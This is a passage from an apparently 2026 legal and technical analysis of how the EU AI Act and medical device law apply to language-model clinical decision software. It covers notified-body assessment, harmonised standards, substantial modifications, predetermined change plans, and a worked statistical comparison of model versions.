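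Asking for the doctor's view first gives the doctor something to compare with the proposal. This isn't sufficient, since the dermatologists had all answered first and still gave up correct answers. Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion and found that both improved on conventional resources, so the order may matter less than designers hope. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can absorb a clinician's diagnosis and return it as if it were an independent conclusion. The software should therefore store the doctor's view without sending it to the model until the model has answered. In an emergency department, it would be reasonable to ask for the doctor's view first only for dangerous drugs and serious diagnoses, because doctors who have to type something for every patient will soon do so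 without thinking.

There is less direct evidence for flagging uncertainty, and a model's stated confidence is a doubtful basis for a flag. Better signals include missing laboratory values and different answers when the software runs the same case several times. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are flagged, including 8 of the 12 harmful ones. The error rate is then 8% among flagged proposals and about 0.4% among the rest, so doctors know where to spend their time. But four harmful proposals have no flag, and doctors may read that as approval. The maker must also test whether doctors do this, and the separate check of every dose against safe limits should run whether or not there is a flag.

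### Operators in control rooms

There is much less evidence for Example B, because all the trials above involve clinicians. The closest evidence is a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the review as explaining both complacency and the uncritical adoption of automated advice by how people allocate their attention. An operator facing dozens of alarms has very little attention to spare, so there is no good reason to expect operators to catch more errors than doctors do.

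The maker of Example B could show the three or four alarms that led to each recommendation, so that the operator can check the recommendation against the instruments. Plants that already train operators on simulators could add faults for which the software recommends closing the wrong valve, and record how many operators close it.

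## Passing the conformity assessment

Before the company behind Example A can sell its software as a high-risk system, a notified body must examine the company's evidence on risks, data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(3), which the European Parliament and Council rewrote in 2026, makes this examination part of the assessment that the MDR already requires. Device makers know that procedure well, but the language model adds a new difficulty because it belongs to another company and the notified body may want to inspect it.

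### The procedure in order

For software in class IIb or III, the usual MDR route combines an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system with a review of its technical file. In class III, the notified body reviews the file of every device. In class IIb it may review a sample, but a company with only one product will have that product's file reviewed either way. For Example A, the steps are these:

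1. The company chooses a notified body that has authority over its kind of product and applies. It may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment.
2. The notified body audits the quality management system against the MDR and Article 17 of the AI Act.
3. It reviews the technical file against the MDR's safety and performance requirements and Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. It can ask questions, demand further tests and run its own.
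4. If the product passes, the notified body issues a certificate under the MDR, valid for at most five years.
5. The company signs the EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark with the notified body's number.
6. The notified body returns at least once a year to audit the company, and occasionally comes unannounced.

The Act has its own certificate for systems that a notified body assesses under the Act alone, but Article 43(3) omits the paragraphs on that certificate. A hospital buying Example A should therefore expect to see one certificate.

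The company also needs only one technical file. MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to add the AI tests, reports and procedures to their existing device documentation, provided that the result fully covers both laws. The test of 1,000 emergency cases supports both the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires and the clinical evaluation under the MDR. But the clinical evaluation must show that patients benefit, and a count of harmful recommendations doesn't show that.

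One declaration of conformity covers every EU law that applies to the product. If the system processes personal data, as Example A does, the declaration must also state that it complies with data protection law. The company is responsible for that statement, and a notified body's certificate is not evidence that it is true. Software delivered only digitally can carry a digital CE mark, as long as users can easily find the mark. The company must keep the declaration and the technical file for ten years after the product goes on the market.

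### One quality management system

A quality management system is the set of written procedures by which a company designs, tests, changes and monitors its products. Most device makers build theirs on ISO 13485, the standard for medical devices. Article 17 of the Act lists 13 elements that a high-risk AI provider's quality management system must contain, and Article 17(3) lets companies add them to a system they already run under sector law. The table compares the main elements.

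| Element of Article 17 | Usual state of an ISO 13485 system | What the maker of Example A would add |
|---|---|---|
| Design control, testing and validation | Well developed | Procedures for changing the model's standing instructions and the retrieved guidelines |
| Data management | Covers records, with little on training data | Rules for collecting, labelling, storing and deleting case records |
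| Risk management | Follows ISO 14971 | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Resources, including security of supply | Approval and monitoring of suppliers | A plan for the day the supplier retires the model |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Required by the MDR | The Act's own reporting duties |
| Accountability | Management responsibility in general terms | A named person for each AI duty |

Article 43(3) originally did not mention Article 17, so it was unclear whether a notified body for medical devices had to check these additions. The amended version requires it to. The European Parliament and Council call the change a technical correction, although it gives the notified body more to audit.

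Article 17 requires the quality management system to be proportionate to the provider's size, and the amendment's preamble extends a simplified way of complying, previously open only to microenterprises, to all small and medium-sized companies. These provisions will help the maker of Example A less than it seems, because the MDR still requires a working quality management system for the device.

### What the notified body can demand

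Annex VII of the Act describes how a notified body assesses a high-risk system. Article 43(3) applies these parts of it to medical devices and other Section A products:

| Point in Annex VII | Power or consequence | In Example A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 | It reads the procedures and interviews staff |
| 4.3 | It gets full access to training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as its task requires | It examines fine-tuning records and test cases, perhaps over a secure remote connection |
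| 4.4 | It can require more evidence or tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory | It tries the software on cases the company has never seen |
| 4.5 | It gets access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, on a reasoned request, once all other reasonable means have proved insufficient | It asks to examine the supplier's language model |
| 4.6, fifth paragraph | If the training data fall short, the provider must retrain the system before applying again | The company retrains the model or replaces it |
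| 5 | It audits the provider periodically and can visit the places where design, development and testing happen | It visits the company's offices |

The notified body's most useful power may be running independent tests. If it tries 300 cases of its own and finds no harmful recommendations, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The company's own test of 1,000 cases can support a tighter limit, but the company might have tuned the software to similar cases.

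A notified body's access to data may conflict with Article 4a, which requires a provider that uses data on ethnicity to look for bias to keep the data from other parties and later delete them. On a literal reading, the notified body is one of those other parties, so it could not use the data to repeat the bias test, and the data may already have been deleted when it asks. The Act has no rule for resolving this conflict. The provider could agree on the bias test with the notified body in advance, have an assessor watch it run without seeing individual records, and keep the results for each group after deleting the ethnicity labels.

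### When the model belongs to someone else

The maker of Example A can show an assessor its own fine-tuning records and test cases. It does not have the supplier's training text, or the model's parameters if it uses the model over an API. Annex VII gives the notified body a right of access but does not say what happens if an outside supplier refuses. In practice the maker would bear the consequences, because a notified body cannot issue a certificate if it cannot verify compliance.

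The notified body will arguably seldom need access to the model itself. Annex VII allows access to data only as far as the assessment requires, and to parameters only as a last resort. An assessor can instead test the finished system over the same API that the product uses. This argument is persuasive for accuracy and robustness, because an assessor would learn far more about whether the software doses children correctly from a few hundred well-chosen cases than from billions of parameters. The notified body would still need assurance that hospitals will use the version it tested.

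If tests are not enough, the supplier could answer the notified body's questions in confidence, or let an assessor run experiments on the supplier's computers, without revealing anything to the software company. The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires is the obvious place to commit to this. The MDR already allows audits at a supplier's premises where appropriate, so the idea would not be new to device assessors. But a supplier with hundreds of such customers will not want to host hundreds of auditors. A single examination that several notified bodies accepted would make more sense, but the Act does not provide for one.

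If the company ran an open model on its own computers, the assessor would have access to the parameters but not necessarily the training data, because many suppliers of open models don't publish it.

A notified body may still insist on seeing the supplier's training data. Whether it is entitled to do so depends on the disputed scope of Article 10. On the broad reading, the article's data rules cover the supplier's training text, and no test of the finished product can prove that the text meets them. The notified body could then refuse the certificate. The Act's remedy is retraining, but a company that cannot retrain the model could only switch to another supplier, which would probably have the same problem.

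A notified body is unlikely to take the broad reading that far, since it would exclude nearly every commercial language model from certified devices. But assessors may well differ on how much they want to know about the training text, and a company can find out only by asking. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could settle the question. Until then, the maker of Example A should ask a notified body about this before applying, preferably before choosing a model.

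### Who may assess

The amended Article 43(3) lets notified bodies already designated under a sector's own law, such as the MDR, assess AI in the interim, but only if the national authority checked them against four paragraphs of Article 31 when it designated them. Those paragraphs require independence from the companies they assess, professional competence, and enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and the AI Act's requirements. Many MDR designations are older than the Act, and it is hard to see how an authority could have checked in 2020 whether a body's staff understood requirements adopted in 2024.

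Bodies that use the interim power must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The better reading is that a body that has applied in time can go on assessing while it waits for a decision, because the article sets a deadline for applying but does not end the power on that date. The preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but a power that ended then would expire six months before the high-risk duties start for medical devices and would be of little use. A company should still ask its notified body when it expects to be designated, because a certificate from a body without authority would be useless.

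The amendment is also meant to make designation easier. A body can submit one application and undergo one assessment for both the AI Act and the sector law, and an AI Act designation then covers every Section A law under which the body is already designated. The single application is available only where the sector law provides for it. The preamble names the MDR and IVDR as examples of such laws, but the amendment changed neither, and the MDR's designation rules predate the AI Act. Medical notified bodies may therefore have to apply separately for now, though they can reuse documents and certificates from their existing designation.

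The new Annex XIV defines what each body may assess. It combines codes for the product with codes for the technology:

| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AIP 0111 | Medical devices under the MDR | Example A |
| AIP 0112 | Diagnostics under the IVDR | A version of Example A that interprets only blood tests |
| AIP 0107 | Pressure equipment | AI that shuts down a chemical reactor |
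| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video, other than generative AI | Software that finds strokes on scans |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models | Example A |
| AIH 0401 | Emerging technologies that no other code covers, including agentic AI | Possibly a version of Example A that orders tests by itself |

Example A needs a notified body with both AIP 0111 and AIH 0301. A body with long experience of software that reads scans may have only the code for images, in which case its AI Act designation would not cover the job.

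The last row leaves unclear which codes apply to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. Most current agentic systems use a language model, so they already count as generative AI under AIH 0301. But AIH 0401 also lists agentic AI, even though it covers only what other codes do not. An authority might require both codes, or only one. If the maker of Example A plans to let the software order blood tests, it should look for a body that has applied for both.

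### Capacity, time and cost

About 50 notified bodies had an MDR designation in 2025. They can handle a normal year's devices only if each has the right staff, and few people understand both clinical evidence and language models. MDR certificates have commonly taken 13 to 18 months from application. A company that expects its assessment to take 18 months and wants an AI-compliant certificate on 2 August 2028 would have to apply by early February 2027, before it had most of the standards or the Commission's guidance on combining the two laws.

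Companies can instead put the product on the market under the MDR alone before August 2028, in which case the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Many will probably prefer this, which would spread the demand for AI assessments over several years but could also cause a rush of ordinary MDR applications in 2027.

Published cost estimates are rough. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for the added cost of compliance for certain high-risk systems. This covers compliance in general, not a notified body's fee, and it looks low for Example A. If a notified body charges €3,000 a day for an expert reviewer, fourteen extra days on the AI requirements would cost €42,000, and the company would also have to pay emergency doctors to judge test cases. The MDR requires notified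 bodies to publish their standard fees, so a company can compare prices, but it can't tell from a fee list how many days an assessor will need for a kind of product that few assessors have seen.

### The state of the standards

An assessor would check the product against harmonised standards from JTC 21, a joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The table takes its list of drafts from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, and their stages, as reported in July, from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

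| Standard | Subject | Closest article of the Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
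| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | Consultation over, new vote to follow |
| prEN 18285 | Framework for conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

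The letters "pr" mark a draft, so EN 18286 is the only finished standard in the table.

According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The standard covers quality management, where medical device makers are already strongest, and is not specific to any sector. It therefore changes rather little for them, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". A company with an ISO 13485 system can use the standard as a checklist for what Article 17 adds.

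The legal effect of EN 18286 is slightly unclear. The standard covers Article 17, which is in Section 3 of Chapter III, but the first paragraph of Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity for the technical requirements in Section 2. The amendment added a sentence to Article 40 which implies that standards can give a presumption for both sections, and authorities will presumably treat EN 18286 as giving one for Article 17.

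The gaps are more serious for language models than they appear in the table. The draft on accuracy concerns computer vision, so it is of no use for software that reads notes and writes advice. An international committee is still developing the closest counterpart in the Luxembourg list, ISO/IEC 23282, which covers the evaluation of natural language processing. Without such a standard, the maker of Example A and its notified body will have to agree on how to measure wrong diagnoses and how many are acceptable.

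In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards and make them available by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The target now looks out of reach for most of the standards. Drafts that were in consultation over the summer still need revision and a vote, and the European Commission then reviews the substance of each published standard before citing it. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. Most of the others are very unlikely to have legal effect before 2027.

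The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised a related concern about transparency in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The standards will in practice decide how much bias testing or logging is enough, so it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the work. Slower drafting would address the critics' concerns but leave companies without standards for longer.

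If the standards remain delayed, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it writes itself, with a similar legal effect. In October 2026 it proposed to clarify when it may use them, set clearer deadlines for standards and let companies rely on interim results, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, but even four years would have been too slow for the AI Act.

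### Where a company may assess itself

Missing standards delay and complicate the assessment of Example A, but they do not change who carries it out. They do change who assesses certain toys and other Section A products whose makers can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. If such a product contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) lets the manufacturer avoid a notified body only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act.

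The amendment states that high-risk AI does not by itself require such a manufacturer to use a notified body. Manufacturers cannot yet rely on this, because none of the Section 2 requirements named in the condition has a harmonised standard. The only standard with legal effect covers Article 17, which is outside Section 2. If the high-risk duties started tomorrow, the maker of even a simple talking toy with a safety function built on a language model would have to use a notified body. Such manufacturers will still need one in August 2028 if even one of the necessary standards is missing.

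Providers of Annex III systems, except biometric ones, assess their own systems, whether or not standards exist. Example B in a critical gas network and the emergency-call triage assistant therefore need no notified body. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical file, confirms that the design process and the monitoring plan match the file, and signs the declaration. This is much cheaper and quicker, but no outsider will have tested the advice before an operator or a call-taker relies on it. A gas company that buys Example B might reasonably demand an independent test in its contract.

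### Removing double work

The amendment gives the Commission two tasks meant to spare companies from duplicating work. One is to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the Act's requirements into existing documentation, risk management and quality management. The guidelines will explain the duties but will not remove any.

The delegated acts on overlapping duties, due by 2 August 2027 under Article 2(13), can go further and limit any duty in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 that a Section A law already matches, provided that overall protection does not fall. The acts must name the systems and duties concerned and the conditions for each limit. These articles do not include Article 43, so a notified body will still assess Example A, perhaps against fewer AI requirements.

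Parliament and Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. An act that the Commission adopts on the last permitted day might not enter into force until February 2028, six months before the duties start. A company that applies to its notified body in 2027 will have to prepare for duties that may no longer apply by the time it receives its certificate.

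The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the sector laws together. A single standard combining ISO 13485 and EN 18286 would probably save device makers more work than any guideline. But these joint standards are supposed to build on the AI standards, most of which do not exist yet.

### Whether the overlap is real duplication

How much the delegated acts should remove depends on how much the two laws repeat each other. The amendment's preamble states that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, but elsewhere calls for standards that avoid unnecessary duplication of assessments, testing, documentation and reporting. Critics such as Raposo see overregulation.

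Zanon Diaz and colleagues disagree that the Act duplicates the MDR, though they don't dispute the complaint about the burden. They find that the two sets of duties differ "in scope and depth", including in risk management, data governance, validation, explainability and monitoring. They also expect that retaining large amounts of data will be difficult. They studied factory inspection, where no patient or doctor sees the output, so the differences may be larger for a product like Example A. MDCG similarly encourages companies to integrate the two sets of requirements, but insists that they expand existing processes to cover what the Act adds.

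The AI Act's articles differ in how much they change what the maker of Example A does. Without Article 17, very little would change, because the MDR already requires a quality management system. Without Article 9, the company would still have found and fixed the invented kidney values, which are an ordinary safety hazard under ISO 14971, but it might not have looked for weaker pain relief in one ethnic group. Without Article 10, it would still need clinical evidence for its intended patients, but it would have no express duty to examine where its fine-tuning records came from or which patients they left out.

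By this test, the critics are right about procedures but mostly wrong about evidence. The Commission could limit much of Article 17 for medical devices without patients losing anything, and parts of Article 9 if it kept that article's coverage of risks to fundamental rights. That would remove paperwork that companies resent, but it might not save them much money, since the main expenses are clinical testing and time spent arguing with an assessor about requirements that have no standard. (The Commission's separate proposal to move medical devices to Section B would remove far more.) Limiting Article 12 would be much harder to justify, because the MDR does not expressly require software to record the advice it gave.

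## Handling updates and systems that keep changing

A certificate for Example A, the emergency-department software, is evidence about the version that the notified body examined. That is usually enough for a lift or a pacemaker, because the product changes little after testing. But Example A could differ from its technical file within months, because the supplier may retire the language model, a hospital may replace its dosing guideline, or the company may rewrite the model's standing instructions after a complaint. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for some such changes but not others, and the boundary between them is one of the least settled parts of the law.

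### The tests for a change

A change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the technical requirements or changes the assessed intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider never sells the modified version to new customers.

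Read literally, the word "affected" would cover even improvements, because accuracy is one of the technical requirements and nearly every change to a language-model tool alters its accuracy a little. The Act's preamble gives this reading some support, because it names a change of operating system as something that may affect compliance. The Commission's Blue Guide is more lenient. Schnurr summarises its test as a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it makes new safeguards necessary, because it adds a hazard, increases the risk or goes beyond what the maker first assessed. The lenient reading is probably right, since the preamble also refers to the established notion of substantial modification in product law, and the literal reading would require a notified body to assess most bug fixes. Even after a substantial modification, the Blue Guide doesn't require the maker to repeat tests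 on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

Article 43(4) also contains an exception for predetermined changes. If a high-risk system "continues to learn" after sale, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of those changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

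Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Suppose Example A remembered the doses that doctors at each hospital accepted and treated them as local practice. If each round of learning raised the usual dose of a drug by 5% and the doctors accepted the increase, ten rounds would raise it by 63%. A frozen model can have the same problem, because a summary it wrote on Monday may be in the record it reads on Friday. Article 15(4) probably doesn't cover that case, but the provider must still address it under Article 9 as an ordinary risk. Labelling machine-written text in the record would be a sensible start.

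Medical device law has its own tests for changes. For class III software, Annex IX of the MDR requires the notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The notified body decides whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment. For most class IIb software, the maker instead tells the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality management system or to the range of devices that system covers. The phrase "significant change" comes from the MDR's transitional rules, which let older devices stay on the market only if their design and intended purpose did not change significantly. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on that phrase, MDCG 2020-3, has a flowchart and software examples, and Schnurr recommends it as a model for the AI Act.

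Under the MDR's rules on device identifiers, software needs a new identifier if a new or modified algorithm changes its original performance, its safety or the interpretation of data, but not for bug fixes and security patches. By that standard, replacing the language model in Example A is a major change.

### How the two laws fit together

The Medical Device Coordination Group treats substantial modification as an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act, so a maker has to assess every change under both the Act and the MDR. A change that is minor under the MDR may not be minor under the Act.

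The group's position on predetermined changes is more helpful. If the maker specified a change in advance and the notified body assessed it at the start, the group says the change should not count as a change to the certified device under Annex IX of the MDR either. The maker should include this rule in its change-management procedure and document both the performance it expects at the outset and how it will validate and manage later changes.

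This would spare makers a second approval, but it depends on non-binding guidance. The MDR contains no exception for planned changes, although the Commission's pending reform of the MDR includes new rules on changes. A notified body could therefore accept a plan under the AI Act and still want to review each update under the MDR. The company should settle this with its notified body before the first assessment.

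Commission guidelines on substantial modification should eventually help, but they do not seem to have appeared. The Commission promised them for 2026 in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a statement that MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) dates to 4 December 2025. Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported a new draft template for fundamental rights assessments in late November but no guidelines on modifications. Medical companies may have to wait longer, because the Medical Device Coordination Group plans to work out how the guidelines apply to devices only after the Commission has published them.

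### Seven ways a language-model tool changes

| Change | Test most likely to decide | Is the answer settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data of the same kind | Effect on compliance, unless planned | No, if results shift between patient groups |
| Fine-tuning on a new kind of data | Effect on compliance, unless planned | Mostly, in favour of a new assessment |
| The supplier's new model version | Effect on compliance, with doubt about whether a plan helps | No |
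| New standing instructions | Intended purpose, then effect on compliance | Yes for a new purpose, no for new wording |
| New retrieved documents | Intended purpose if they cover a new subject | No |
| Stored memory | Articles 43(4) and 15(4), if memory counts as learning | No |
| New tools for an agent | Effect on compliance, often also intended purpose | Mostly, in favour of a new assessment |

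Retraining is often routine maintenance, but it can also change the level of risk. Schnurr gives the example of a recruitment tool that its user periodically retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may make it perform slightly differently for different demographic groups. The equivalent for Example A would be a yearly update of the fine-tuning records. If the software became better for most patients but slightly worse for children, the maker could hardly say that the level of risk was unchanged. Fine-tuning on a new kind of data, such as ambulance notes, more clearly goes beyond routine maintenance because the original assessment contains no evidence about such data.

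Editing the language model's instructions is the easiest change to make and the easiest to underestimate. If the notified body assessed the software for adults, an instruction to advise on children changes its intended purpose. An instruction about the layout of the answer normally doesn't, but it can still alter the advice. The maker therefore has to rerun at least some of its tests after every edit, if only to find out whether the edit was minor. Schnurr lists revised instructions that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can affect compliance.

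Retrieval systems are designed to let hospitals replace an outdated dosing table with the current one, and requiring a new assessment each time would be unreasonable. The best argument against requiring one is that the notified body assessed a product that searches the hospital's current guidelines, so new guidelines are part of its normal operation. This argument fails if a hospital adds documents on a subject the tests never covered, such as chemotherapy. The maker could define the permitted subjects in its technical file and have the software reject everything else.

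Stored memory may count as learning. If Example A stores a doctor's correction and puts it into the next prompt, its answers change with experience, although the model's parameters stay the same. The preamble describes learning systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits stored memory rather well. On that reading, the provider would benefit from the exception for predetermined changes but also have the duty on feedback loops. A provider who denied that memory was learning would avoid the duty but lose the exception.

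The law is clearest about new tools for agents. As an example of a change that affects compliance, Schnurr cites new functions that let a system use external tools and work more autonomously. If Example A could order blood tests, a wrong suggestion would have consequences before any doctor had read it. For Example B, the control-room software, a new tool might also count as a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines the term much as the AI Act does. One factor in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is whether an update introduces new threat vectors or enables new attack scenarios, and a tool that reads incoming e-mail would do both.

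Two other kinds of change are easy to miss because they leave the model and the instructions given to it untouched. One is a change to a safeguard, such as raising the limit above which separate software blocks a dose. The other is a change to the human oversight that the notified body relied on, such as dropping the pharmacist's check from the instructions for use. Schnurr includes both in a proposed typology for the Commission's guidelines.

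### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the supplier of Example A's language model announces that it will retire the model in six months. The company anticipated this, and its technical file describes how it will choose and test a replacement. Whether this plan lets the company avoid a new assessment depends on which provision the company relies on.

Article 43(4) is a weak basis because its exception is for systems that continue to learn, and Example A doesn't learn when its maker connects it to a different model. The Medical Device Coordination Group also describes the option of a plan only for systems that continue to learn.

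The definition in Article 3(23) is more promising, because it excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment, whether or not the system learns. The exception in Article 43(4) would still have a purpose under this reading, which matters because courts avoid readings that make a provision superfluous. Without the exception, an authority might doubt that a provider can "plan" changes which a system makes by itself and which nobody can list beforehand. Schnurr discusses a supplier's model swap under both provisions and leaves the answer open, suggesting that it may depend on how broad the initial assessment was.

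A harder objection is that the replacement model did not exist when the company wrote its plan, so the notified body could judge the testing procedure but not the model. But the Act accepts plans for learning systems, even though no assessor has seen their future parameters either. This answer works fairly well for the next version of the same model, with the same inputs and a similar design. It is much less convincing for another supplier's model, which may have different weaknesses and training data, and would reopen the dispute about Article 10.

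A planned swap to a later version of the same model therefore probably isn't a substantial modification, if the plan is specific and the new version passes its tests. Because this is uncertain, until the Commission publishes its guidelines the company should ask for its notified body's view of the plan in writing and keep enough time and money for a new assessment.

An unannounced update is worse, because the company could end up selling a version that nobody has assessed. Article 3(23) doesn't limit who can make the change, so it could cover a supplier that alters the model behind the same name. Read literally, Article 25(1) would make the supplier the new provider, since it applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. An authority is unlikely to accept that reading if the company chose an API address that always leads to the latest model. A contract that fixes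 the model version protects the company better.

### What a change plan contains

The Act says little about what a plan should contain, beyond the description that Annex IV requires. For Example A, a workable one might look like this:

| Part | Content for Example A |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A later version of the same supplier's model, with the same inputs and outputs |
| Excluded changes | New patient groups, new tools, weaker dose limits, a different supplier |
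| Tests | 1,000 paired cases, some of them new each time, and a separate set of dangerous cases |
| Pass marks | Limits fixed in advance for overall accuracy, severe errors and each important patient group |
| Release | A trial in which doctors do not see the new model's proposals, then one hospital, then the rest |
| Way back | The old version stays available for 90 days, with set conditions for returning to it |
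| Records | A new version number in the logs, and new accuracy figures in the instructions for use |

The company has to choose how broad to make the plan. A broader plan means fewer later assessments, but it takes longer to assess and gives the notified body more to object to. A plan that permitted "improvements to the model" would be so vague that it would hardly describe a change.

Schnurr points out that testing an update inside a product already on the market could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and deployment could trigger a new assessment. Running the new model in the background, with its proposals hidden from the doctors, makes it much easier to defend the test as research. Since the 2026 amendment, makers of Section A products can also use the Act's own procedure for tests in real-world conditions, though medical device law has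 separate rules on clinical investigations.

Makers who sell in the United States will know a more developed version of this. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

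- a description of the modifications;
- a protocol for data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, and of how the modifications affect one another.

The American plans cover both manual and automatic changes, so makers there do not have to argue about whether their product "continues to learn". This is the better rule, because what matters for a patient is whether someone tested the change. But the FDA also recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific modifications that the maker can verify and validate, and wants the device to stay within its intended use. It would probably not approve a plan to replace the language model with whatever the supplier offers next, either.

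The two systems may converge. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has been preparing guidance on such plans, and the Medical Device Coordination Group expects it to serve as a basis for future EU guidance.

### Testing a model swap in Example A

Suppose the company gives the old and new models the same 1,000 cases, and a panel of emergency doctors judges every proposal without knowing which model wrote it.

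| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 45 | 55 |

The old model is right in 900 cases and the new one in 915. Only the 75 cases in which one model is right and the other wrong tell the company anything about the difference between them:

difference = (45 − 30) / 1,000 = 1.5 percentage points

standard error = √(45 + 30 − (45 − 30)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.86 points

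95% interval = 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.86, or about −0.2 to +3.2 points

The company's plan uses a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version could be worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case one point. The lower end of the interval is −0.2, so the data rule out a loss of a full point and the new model passes. The interval includes zero, so the data don't prove that the new model is better.

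Using the same cases for both models makes the test much more precise. If the company had tested each model on a different set of 1,000 cases and got the same two scores, the interval would have been about −1.04 to +4.04, and the new model would have narrowly failed.

Suppose the panel also counts severe errors, meaning proposals that could kill or permanently injure a patient. The old model made 4 and the new one makes 9. The overall result still favors the new model, with 85 errors instead of 100, because a fatal dose and a slightly unhelpful diagnosis each count as one error. If the severe error rates held at a hospital with 50,000 recommendations a year, severe errors would rise from 200 to 450.

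The increase in severe errors may be due to chance. With so few of them, a standard paired test would not find the difference significant at the usual 5% level, but this only means that 1,000 ordinary cases are too few to settle the matter. If the plan allowed the update because the increase was unproven, patients would bear the risk that it is real. The company should have to show that severe errors are rare enough. One way is to require the upper end of the 95% interval for severe errors (the Wilson interval, as before) to stay below 1.2%, however good the model's average. The old model's 4 severe errors give an upper end of about 1.0%, which passes, while the new model's 9 give about 1.7%, which fails.

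The plan's separate set of dangerous cases would settle the question sooner than another thousand ordinary ones.

A good plan also has to state which version each update is compared with. If the company compares each update only with the one before, several small losses can pass. Five updates that each lowered performance by half a point would leave the software 2.5 points worse than the version the notified body saw. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). In their simulations, performance regularly declined over time under simple approval rules that did not control the rate of wrong approvals, while stricter statistical rules limited bad updates without blocking many good ones. The simplest precaution is to compare every update with the originally certified version as well. American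 law has a similar safeguard. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one may not use a version changed under a plan for that comparison.

Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic review of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to the compliance burden. The extra work should be small for a company that already compares each version with the original.

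### Adaptive and agentic systems

A change plan works best for a single product with one maker. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four linked AI systems, each from a different company and with its own conformity assessment. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give, and the third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward, tighter for high-risk patients and looser for the rest. The fourth allocates beds, partly based on the third system's output.

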